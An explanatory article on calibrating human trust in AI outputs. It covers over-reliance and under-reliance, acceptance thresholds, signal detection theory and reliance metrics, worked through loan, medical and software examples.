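# Appropriate trust in AI: why people still trust AI systems too much or too little

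## What does it mean to trust an AI system appropriately?

Appropriate trust in an AI system is trust that matches how well the system performs on the task at hand. The issue arises whenever a person has the final say over an AI system's output, such as a loan officer deciding whether to act on a model's credit score for an applicant. If the model gives a high score to someone who will not be able to repay, and the officer follows it, the bank makes a loan that ends in default. If the high score is correct but the officer doubts it and turns the applicant down, the bank loses a good customer and the applicant goes without a loan they deserved.

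The officer cannot get rid of one error simply by leaning the other way. An officer who follows every score will never reject a correct one, but will repeat every mistake the model makes. An officer who ignores the model escapes its mistakes and also loses whatever it gets right. The same holds for anyone who supervises an AI system, in the sense of deciding whether to accept, check or reject what it produces. There are four possible results:

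| | Supervisor accepts the output | Supervisor rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

A supervisor who checks still ends up accepting or rejecting, so checking does not add a fifth result. The two errors have standard names. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

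An officer who accepts every score falls in the top left cell whenever the model is right, which is most of the time if the model is very accurate. Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, however good the results, because the officer is merely complying. They require discrimination, which means the supervisor must be able to tell the system's correct outputs from its wrong ones, case by case, and act on the difference. Researchers have built several competing metrics on that idea.

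### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what the officer thinks of the model and what she does with its scores. The usual way of separating the two goes back to research on autopilots, process controllers and other automatic machinery. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defined trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022), a report on research needs for the US military, uses the same definition.

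The condition about uncertainty and loss excludes cases where either is missing. An officer who already knows that an applicant will repay has no need to trust the score, and neither does one who is trying out the model on invented applicants. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make risk a strict requirement. On their account, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust.

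Earlier researchers had used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguished these meanings with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system produces, whatever one believes about it. They separated the two for a practical reason. An operator may leave a machine switched off because she distrusts it or because she has no time to set it up. If trust meant use, both would count as distrust, and an engineer who tried to restore her trust would be solving the wrong problem in the second case.

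Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how well it performs on the task. Jacovi and colleagues stress that trust and trustworthiness are independent, so people can distrust a reliable model and trust an unreliable one.

Trust affects how much people rely on a system, but so do other factors, an important one being self-confidence. Operators who think highly of their own skill and poorly of the machine tend to do the job by hand, while those who doubt themselves tend to hand it over. People may also have to use a system they distrust. Software development seems to be a large-scale example of people's use of AI diverging from their trust in it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) presents a survey of more than 49,000 developers in which the use of AI tools rose while trust in them fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026),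 84% of respondents used such tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, yet more of them distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). People can also avoid human advice that they trust. In the interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent.

The developers are not necessarily making a mistake. A programmer can distrust a tool but still use it every day and test all its output. The National Academies point out that it can even make sense to rely on an AI system that does a task worse than the person would, if this frees the person's attention for something more important. So researchers can't tell from a survey of trust whether people rely on a system well, or from a record of how often people use it what they think of it.

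### From misuse and disuse to appropriate trust

Parasuraman and Riley named the two errors in a 1997 article on how people use automation, before the theory of trust covered them. They called over-reliance "misuse" and connected it with failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They called neglecting or underusing automation "disuse". They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who have to work with it.

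They traced disuse largely to false alarms. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once in 1,000 readings, and an alarm catches it every time but also goes off by mistake in 1% of normal readings. In 1,000 readings there will be one true alarm and about ten false ones. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven, but ignoring the one true alarm may be disastrous. If designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is, even sensible operators will learn to ignore the alarm.

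Misuse and disuse describe behaviour. Lee and See asked what state of mind would prevent them, and gave examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Raising trust in automation might have helped in the mills, but the ship's crew already trusted it too much. Lee and See therefore advised designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

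They described the match between trust and capability by three conditions. Calibration is the most familiar. Imagine a graph with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Above the diagonal the person over-trusts the system, and below it the person under-trusts it. (Lee and See's own word for the second is "distrust", which other authors reserve for an active belief that a system may fail one. A newcomer who has never seen the system neither trusts nor distrusts it in that sense.)

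Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of a system's capability. Resolution is poor if a system's accuracy drops 40 points, from 95% to 55%, but the user's trust in it drops only 5 points, from 80% to 75%.

Specificity concerns what a person's trust applies to. Functional specificity is high when a person trusts or doubts particular functions and modes of a system, and low when they have a single opinion of the whole. Temporal specificity is high when trust keeps up with moment-to-moment changes, including changes in the situation, and low when it follows only the long-run trend. The researcher Robert Hoffman, whom Jacovi and colleagues quote, gives an example of both. He is sure that his word processor will handle a simple document and equally sure that it will crash on a long one with many high-resolution images. After each upgrade, he becomes wary again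 of functions he had trusted before. A single rating of his trust in the program would leave out most of this information.

A person's trust can also match a system's capability by luck. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust "warranted" only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their test is whether the user's trust would change if someone changed how well the system works. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the user may well be right to expect good results. But this trust is unwarranted even while the model works well, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change.

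Authors differ on whether appropriate trust has to be warranted. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 65 papers and found that authors often used "appropriate trust", "calibrated trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably, sometimes with several definitions for the same term. One paper defined appropriate trust as the share of tasks in which people followed the model when it was right and did not when it was wrong, which is a measure of reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues propose that trust is appropriate when a person's belief about the system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, whatever the belief rests on. This definition is simpler and avoids questions about the causes of trust, which are hard to settle in practice. Requiring trust to be warranted is still useful for a supervisor,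 because developers update AI systems and a system may meet cases unlike those it handled well before. Trust that only happened to match the old performance gives no protection when this happens.

### Why average trust is too weak a target

Suppose the bank's model scores equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants. It is right 90% of the time for salaried applicants and 50% of the time for self-employed ones, which makes it right 70% of the time overall. The loan officer knows the overall figure and trusts every score to that degree. Her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but only because she trusts the model 20 points too little on each salaried applicant and 20 points too much on each self-employed one, and these errors cancel out. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has no functional specificity, and it has no resolution because it is the same whether the model is 50%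 or 90% accurate.

How much she loses by this depends on how she works. Suppose there are 200 applicants, 100 of each kind, and the model makes 50 mistakes on the self-employed and 10 on the others. The officer has time to check half the files, and a check always reveals a mistake if there is one. Since she trusts all the scores equally, she has no reason to prefer one file to another, and if she picks at random she can expect to find 30 of the 60 mistakes. A colleague who knows the difference between the groups would check the self-employed and find 50, even though both spend the same number of hours and have the same correct opinion of the model's overall accuracy.

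Suppose instead that she cannot check, but can set a score aside and use her own judgement, which is right 80% of the time for both groups. If she trusts the model at 70%, she will always prefer her own judgement and get 160 of the 200 cases right, the same as she would without the model. Her colleague, whose judgement is also right 80% of the time, follows the model on salaried applicants and decides the others alone, so he gets 90 plus 80, or 170, right. This is better than either the person or the model would do alone, which researchers call complementarity.

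This second gain exists only because the person and the model are weak on different cases. If the colleague's own judgement were also right 90% of the time on the salaried and 50% on the self-employed, she could expect 140 correct decisions whether she followed the model or her own judgement, however well she understood the model. The National Academies quote a general version of this point, that calibrating trust makes no difference to the result when the performance of person and machine is highly correlated.

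The colleague's trust in the scores of the self-employed is 50%, which matches their accuracy but is nearly useless because she can't tell which half of the scores are wrong. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a similar model, which does no better than chance on a yes-or-no task. If a user learns from an explanation that the model is more often right about certain groups of people, the user can reasonably trust it more on those groups, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct is different from trusting its general performance, and depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that distinguish the model's correct cases from its incorrect ones. For the self-employed, the pattern might be that most of the wrong scores go to people with less than two years of accounts.

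An average is enough for the bank to decide whether to buy the model, because it is buying the good scores and the bad ones together. The officer has to accept or reject one applicant's score at a time. To do this well, she needs to trust the scores that are likely to be right more than those that are likely to be wrong. The 70% figure is correct, but it doesn't help her tell them apart because it is the same for every score.

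## What does it cost to reject correct work, and to accept wrong work?

A loan officer who knows that a particular score has a 95% chance of being right still has to decide whether 95% is enough. That depends on how much harm it would do to reject a correct score or accept a wrong one, and on how much effort it would take her to check.

### The acceptance threshold

Let p be the chance that a piece of work is correct, R the cost of rejecting it if it is correct, and W the cost of accepting it if it is wrong. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so it costs (1 − p)W on average. Rejecting is a mistake with probability p, so it costs pR. Accepting is cheaper when

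(1 − p)W < pR, which rearranges to p > W/(W + R).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and a supervisor should accept anything that is more likely right than wrong. If accepting wrong work is nine times as bad as rejecting correct work, the threshold is 90%. Only the ratio matters, so she can apply the rule without putting an absolute value on either error.

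R and W measure how much worse each error is than the right decision. For example, if someone has to redo whatever the supervisor rejects, the extra work adds to R. It also lowers W, because someone has to redo wrong work too when the supervisor correctly rejects it.

Doctors know this rule as the threshold model. According to *The threshold model revisited*, Pauker and Kassirer developed it to find the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extreme cases. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

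Suppose a bank earns 1 unit on a loan that the customer repays and loses 30 on one that defaults. For a high score, R is 1 and W is 30, so the threshold is 30/31, or about 96.8%. A score with a 95% chance of being right is just below that threshold. Accepting it costs 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average, and rejecting it costs 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. If these are her only choices, the officer should turn the applicant down, even though 19 out of 20 such applicants would repay.

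### When a check is worth its price

The officer may do better by checking. A check has a price, which she pays whether or not she finds anything, and it has errors of its own. Call the price k, the share of wrong work that the check catches c, and the share of correct work that it wrongly rejects f. The average cost of checking is then

k + (1 − p)(1 − c)W + pfR.

The second term covers wrong work that the officer accepts after checking, and the third covers correct work that she rejects. Suppose that checking an applicant's accounts costs 0.3, catches 80% of wrong scores and leads her to reject 5% of correct ones. At p = 0.95 the three terms are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.0475, which add up to about 0.65. The table compares this total with two variations.

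| | Accept unread | Reject unread | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95, check catches 80% of errors | 1.50 | 0.95 | **0.65** |
| p = 0.95, check catches 30% of errors | 1.50 | **0.95** | 1.40 |
| p = 0.99, check catches 80% of errors | **0.30** | 0.99 | 0.41 |

In the second row, the officer has become worse at checking, perhaps because she is tired or the accounts are harder to read. Each check costs the same as before, but she would now do better to reject every applicant without checking. With these costs, checking is better than rejecting everyone only if she catches at least 60% of the errors.

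In the third row, the check is as good as before, but the model has improved enough that checking is no longer worthwhile. Only one score in a hundred is now wrong, so accepting scores unread costs 0.30. A check also costs 0.30, so even one that never made a mistake would only break even.

With the original check, the officer should reject the work without reading it if p is below about 90.6%, accept it without reading if p is above about 98.5%, and check it when p is in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the same pattern is optimal when a cheap automatic score first tests an AI system's reasoning and a stronger check is available for a fee. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split their single threshold into two once the doctor could order an imperfect test. The range of p in which checking is worthwhile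 narrows as the check becomes less accurate or more expensive. If the officer's check catches only 30% of errors, she should not use it at any value of p.

These limits also determine when miscalibrated trust does harm. Suppose p is really 95%. An officer who believes it is 92% or 98% will check, and will do as well as a perfectly calibrated colleague. One who believes it is 99% will accept without reading the work, which costs 0.85 more than checking. One who believes it is 85% will reject without reading it, which costs 0.30 more than checking. In this example, over-trust therefore costs nearly three times as much as under-trust, even though the over-trusting officer's belief is off by only 4 points and the under-trusting officer's is off by 10.

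The advice to accept unread at 99% is hard to reconcile with Raees and Papangelis's requirement that appropriate reliance involve discriminating between correct and wrong output. An officer who follows it is merely complying, but she has no cheaper option for each score. That depends on the cost of a wrong acceptance. If it were 100 instead of 30, accepting unread would cost 1.00 and checking 0.55, and agents that act on their own may well have rare failures that costly. An officer who has stopped checking is also less likely to notice if the model gets worse. So the bank may have reason to check a sample of scores even when the expected saving from each check is less than its cost.

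### Signal detection theory

So far the catch rate and the false-alarm rate have been separate numbers, but both depend on how suspicious the checker is. An officer who rejects an applicant at the first oddity in the accounts will catch more errors and also turn away more good customers. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on ambiguous evidence, describes the connection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying how people oversee AI. The signal is an error in the system's output. A supervisor who spots one scores a hit, and one who accepts it has a miss. Rejecting correct output is a false alarm. (Some authors turn this round: in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice.)

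We can treat everything the officer notices about a score as adding up to a level of suspicion. Wrong scores arouse more suspicion than correct ones on average, but the two distributions overlap because some reliable customers have messy accounts and some future defaulters have tidy ones. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well she tells wrong scores from correct ones, and is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which she rejects a score. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) points out that a person whose distributions overlap will make mistakes wherever she puts the criterion, and cannot reduce misses by moving it without increasing false alarms.

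Researchers calculate sensitivity from the two rates: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For the officer's check, with 80% hits and 5% false alarms, d′ is about 2.5. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, we can calculate the effect of moving her criterion while keeping this sensitivity. The costs below are for p = 0.95 and include the check's cost of 0.3.

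| | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2.5, lenient | 50% | 0.6% | 1.06 |
| d′ = 2.5, original check | 80% | 5% | 0.65 |
| d′ = 2.5, best criterion | 92% | 14% | 0.55 |
| d′ = 2.5, very suspicious | 98% | 30% | 0.62 |
| d′ = 3, best criterion | 95% | 9% | 0.46 |

From the first row to the fourth, the officer catches more errors but also rejects more good customers. If she is too lenient, checking costs more than rejecting everyone without reading their applications. In the last row, she has become better at telling correct scores from wrong ones, and both of her error rates are lower than in the third row.

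The best criterion depends on the base rate of errors and on the costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formula in a paper on the design of a commercial test of people's skill with AI. In the notation used here, the officer should reject when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong score as from a correct one, where

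β = p/(1 − p) × R/W.

At p = 0.95 this is 19/30, or about 0.63, so she should reject even some applicants whose accounts look slightly more like those of good customers than bad ones. The formula applies the same acceptance threshold to her probability after looking at the account.

If p rises to 0.99, β rises to 3.3. The officer, if she checks at all, should demand much stronger evidence before rejecting anyone, and her best catch rate drops from 92% to 78%. A sensible checker therefore lets through a larger share of the errors when errors are rare. People do shift this way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that annotators missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. When one item in ten was a target, individuals missed 51.1% of the targets on average. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't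 Find It* found that radiologists overlooked a larger share of cancers in their everyday work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

People seem to respond less well to costs. Lynn and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants did not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs. This matters most when errors are rare and very costly, because rarity shifts the criterion toward accepting work and the high cost should shift it back.

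Peh and colleagues use the theory to define over-reliance as using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes. A supervisor with the best possible criterion will still accept some wrong outputs, and their definition doesn't count these as over-reliance, whereas the usual definition counts every wrong output that a supervisor accepts. Their definition is better for judging a supervisor, because no criterion can prevent every miss without rejecting a lot of correct work. The usual definition is easier to apply, because it doesn't require anyone to state how serious each kind of error is.

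Separating sensitivity from the criterion can also reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some explored the evidence with the AI's help but without a recommendation, and some worked alone. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task were no less prone to this. It's not clear that the shift was harmful, because the people who worked alone had been reluctant to report a theme, and neither kind of error is worse in a word puzzle. In a bank, which kind of error people make would matter. Two officers who each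 make ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions are equally accurate, but the mistakes cost 300 if they are all bad loans and 10 if they are all lost customers.

Langer and colleagues extend the framework to unfair outputs. The overseer first has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell which outputs are errors, so nobody can count hits or false alarms.

### How the costs differ between fields

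Doctors can work out how much worse a patient considers one error than the other from the risk at which the patient would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would choose a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20%, he is four times as likely not to have cancer as to have it, so his choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

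How sure he should be before accepting an AI system's result depends on what the system reports. If it gives the all-clear, accepting wrong work means a missed cancer, so W is 4, R is 1, and he should accept only if the all-clear has more than an 80% chance of being right. If it reports cancer, accepting wrong work means a needless biopsy, so W is 1, R is 4, and he should accept the warning if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. He should therefore act on a warning that has a 30% chance of being right, but not rely on an all-clear that has a 75% chance. A single level of trust in the system would be of little use to him. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives the related result that a person working with an alarm should require less evidence of danger when the alarm has sounded than when it has not.

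Radiologists accept an AI's all-clears more often than its warnings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's all-clears but only 84% of its warnings. They rejected 30% of the warnings at first and 12% by the second year.

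These rates don't necessarily mean that they undervalued the warnings, because warnings of a rare condition are often false, as with the alarms that Parasuraman and Riley described. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of breast screening in which 1% of the women have cancer. Only about 7% of those who test positive have it, while more than 99% of negative results are correct. Going straight to a biopsy on a 7% risk would make sense only if a missed cancer were at least 13 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Another scan, which corresponds to the check in the loan example, may be the better choice.

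Raising the predicted risk at which doctors do a biopsy spares some patients a needless one but can miss cancers. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* tested a model that predicts the risk of significant prostate cancer from a scan and a blood test. Compared with a simpler rule, doing biopsies only at a predicted risk of 25% or more would have avoided 44 biopsies and missed no additional cancers. A threshold of 30% would have avoided 65 but missed 6 more cancers. Of the 21 extra biopsies avoided, 6 would have found cancer and 15 were needless, so the higher threshold avoids 2.5 needless biopsies for each additional cancer it misses. The man in the earlier example, who considers a missed cancer as bad as four needless biopsies, should therefore prefer the 25% threshold.

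Better discrimination between women with and without cancer can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review, gives interim results from a Swedish trial with 80,033 women. Screening with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard double reading, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection just missed statistical significance. By contrast, *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* applied an AI system to women whom radiologists had already recalled for more tests. With its cutoff at 1 on a scale from 0 to 95, the system would have prevented 30.1% of the false alarms, but the share of cancers detected would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%.

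How readily a supervisor should reject work also depends on how well they can tell correct work from wrong work. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who diagnose pneumonia and estimated that they regard a missed case as worse than a false diagnosis. Given that preference, less skilled radiologists were right to diagnose pneumonia on weaker evidence, because they would otherwise miss too many cases. Chan and colleagues found that policies that improve skill do better than uniform guidelines. By the same reasoning, if accepting wrong AI work is worse than rejecting correct work, a supervisor who is bad at spotting mistakes should reject more readily than one who is good at it, so a single rule would not suit both.

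Which error is worse depends on the field. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* contrasts a physician who fears a missed diagnosis with a judge who finds it far worse to convict an innocent person than to risk that a guilty one reoffends. Within software development, the balance can change from one file to the next. Suppose a programmer rejects an AI tool's correct change and spends an hour writing her own. If the program is an internal script and a wrong change would also take an hour to repair, her threshold for accepting a change is a 50% chance that it is correct. If the program handles payments and a wrong change would take 99 hours of repairs and refunds, her threshold is 99%. She might reasonably accept the tool's changes to the script at a glance and reject equally good changes to the payment system that she has no time to test.

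### Who pays, and which losses leave a record

R and W have so far covered only the decision-maker's costs, but other people bear much of the cost of both errors. The bank's threshold leaves out the loss to an applicant who would have repaid but is turned down. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* describes a false alarm as a burden on the woman and a drain on the clinic, its staff and society. If the screening misses a cancer, the woman may be diagnosed late.

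The consequences of a mistake can also differ for the supervisor and her employer. If the bank blames an officer for every default but never for a lost customer, her R is zero and her threshold is W/W, or 100%, so her safest course is to reject everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) fixes the false-alarm rate in its model of error detection because a checker who faced no penalty for false alarms could detect every error by rejecting all the work. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend that tests of checking include true but surprising statements among the errors and penalise candidates who change those true statements.

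The effort of checking, by contrast, encourages people to accept the AI's answer, especially since the benefit of checking may go to someone else. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work out her own. Accepting is in her interest as long as the AI's chance of being right is no more than a certain margin below her own. That margin grows with the effort required and shrinks as the stakes rise. She may therefore follow a system she knows is less accurate than she is, and calibrating her trust would not change this, because her trust is already correct. Concern for reputation can produce the opposite error, as *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) shows in its model. If employers rate workers lower for using AI, a worker who is 75% sure of her own answer may keep it even when she knows the AI is right 80% of the time.

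Regulation may add to the pressure to reject AI outputs. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that providers may respond by designing systems that encourage people to overcorrect. This could reduce the benefits of using AI and leave people biased against its outputs instead of towards them.

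Some researchers think the neglect of under-reliance is justified. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) studied community health workers who consult a chatbot, and focused on over-reliance partly on the grounds that its consequences are worse. A worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. One who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so on this view the chatbot has at worst added no value. That is fair only if her usual care would also have been right. Otherwise the patient gets the same wrong dose, and the error is recorded as part of ordinary care.

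Accepting wrong work is also easier to detect than rejecting correct work. When a loan officer accepts a wrong score and the borrower defaults, the bank can connect the default to the score. But if the officer rejects a correct score and turns away a good customer, that customer borrows elsewhere or not at all, and the bank never learns that the score was right. Even wrongly accepted work can be hard to count. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, the pneumonia study covered 4.67 million chest X-rays and counted a case as missed only if the patient returned to the emergency room within ten days and then tested positive. Return visits can't identify healthy patients who took antibiotics unnecessarily.

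Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could count how often radiologists overruled a warning, but an overruled warning is a loss only if the clot was there. Researchers can measure losses from under-trust in experiments, where they know the right answers in advance. An organisation that wants to know its own losses has to follow up some of the work it rejected, for instance by having a second expert review a random sample. Otherwise, its records will include losses from over-trust but few of those from under-trust.

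## How can one tell whether trust is appropriate?

Even a bank that knew the right answer to every case would have to decide what to count when judging whether its staff trust an AI appropriately. Suppose two loan officers, Ana and Ben, work through the same 100 yes-or-no cases. In each case they write down an answer, see an AI's answer and then give a final one. Their first answers are identical. Both the officers' first answers and the AI's are right in 55 cases and wrong in 10. Only the officers are right in another 10, and only the AI is right in the remaining 25. Alone, each officer would get 65 cases right and the AI would get 80.

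Ana always adopts the AI's answer, so she also scores 80. Ben switches to the AI's answer in 20 of the 25 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps his own in 5 of the 10 where only he is right. He changes nothing when the AI agrees with him, so his score is 55 + 20 + 5 = 80. Ben can to some extent tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, as appropriate reliance requires, while Ana merely complies. A researcher with a sound measure should be able to tell the two apart.

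### Asking people how much they trust the system

Questionnaires are the obvious way to measure an attitude such as trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers that tried to calibrate people's trust. Many used established questionnaires, but some asked only a single question, which is less reliable. Comparing the answers with the system's capability is harder, because a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is not on the same scale as an accuracy of 80%.

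Most researchers in the survey avoided this problem by comparing groups. They concluded that trust was calibrated if people rated a more reliable system as more trustworthy than a less reliable one. But suppose people expect a system with 60% accuracy to be right 80% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy to be right 95% of the time. They rank the systems correctly but over-trust both. Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and reliability, which has a similar flaw. If the same people also expected systems with 70% and 80% accuracy to be right 85% and 90% of the time, the correlation would be 1 even though they over-trusted all four systems.

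Some researchers instead worked out the ideal behaviour and measured how far people departed from it. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and could hand images over to an automated aid. Depending on the aid's reliability, handing over 18 images might count as over-trust and handing over 10 as under-trust. Wischnewski and colleagues object that people may hand over work just to save effort, so their behaviour may not reflect their trust.

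Even a perfect questionnaire about the system as a whole would not distinguish Ana from Ben, because both might correctly say that the AI is right 80% of the time.

### Counting agreement and right answers

Researchers who study behaviour often report the agreement fraction, which is how often the final answer matches the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Ana agrees with the AI in all 100 cases and Ben in 90. She switches in all 35 disagreements and he switches in 25, or 71%. These figures show that Ana follows the AI more often, but not whether she should. The 65 cases in which the officers had already given the AI's answer also inflate the agreement fraction. Someone who switched in 25 disagreements chosen at random would have the same agreement and switch fractions as Ben, but could expect only about 76 correct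 answers.

Final accuracy is the most common measure. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 studies. Employers ultimately care about it, but it is the same for Ana and Ben. It can also rise without users getting any better at spotting the AI's mistakes. If an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will tend to improve their results.

A score that combines following good advice with rejecting bad advice can mislead in the same way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications and was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. They scored higher on appropriate reliance, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. However, they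 followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling when it was right.

If an AI is right 75% of the time and someone follows it in a randomly chosen share q of cases, that person acts appropriately in 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) of them, or 0.25 + 0.5q. Raising q from 70% to 80% therefore raises the score from 60% to 65%, even though the person isn't distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice.

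### Three views of the same eight cases

A person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis use these combinations to compare three views of appropriate reliance.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
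| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
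| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies take the traditional view, disregarding the person's first answer. By this measure, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if they had thought of it themselves. Ben therefore over-relies in 15 cases, but in 10 of them he had made the same mistake independently and the advice didn't change his answer.

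Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023 to deal with this, and ten other studies adopt it. It covers only cases in which exactly one of the two answers, the person's first answer or the AI's, is correct. Von Felten and colleagues explain that when the two answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. This restriction excludes 65 of Ben's 100 cases.

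Only two studies take the dominance view, which comes from Cabitza and colleagues. They wanted to know whether the technology's influence on people helps or harms them, which matters most in high-stakes fields such as medicine. The view covers all eight cases, but its labels are confusing. A person who corrects a mistake by taking good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance", although in the other two views this is what people should do.

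"Over-reliance" can also refer to different quantities. If it means the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person ends up with, Ben's rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides the number of right first answers changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements, which makes his rate 5 out of 35, or 14%. A reader who compared two studies' over-reliance rates without checking the formulas could mistake a difference in formulas for a large difference in behaviour.

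### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The appropriateness view uses two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Both are proportions and would ideally be 1.

| | Ana | Ben |
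|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement fraction | 100% | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 100% | 71% |
| AI's wrong answers accepted | 100% | 75% |
| AI's right answers rejected | 0% | 6% |
| Relative AI reliance | 1 | 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0 | 0.5 |

The two scores should be read together, because someone who switches at random in a share q of disagreements will on average have a relative AI reliance of q and a relative self-reliance of 1 − q, which add up to 1 for any q. Ana's scores add up to 1, while Ben's add up to 1.3, and the excess over 1 reflects his ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

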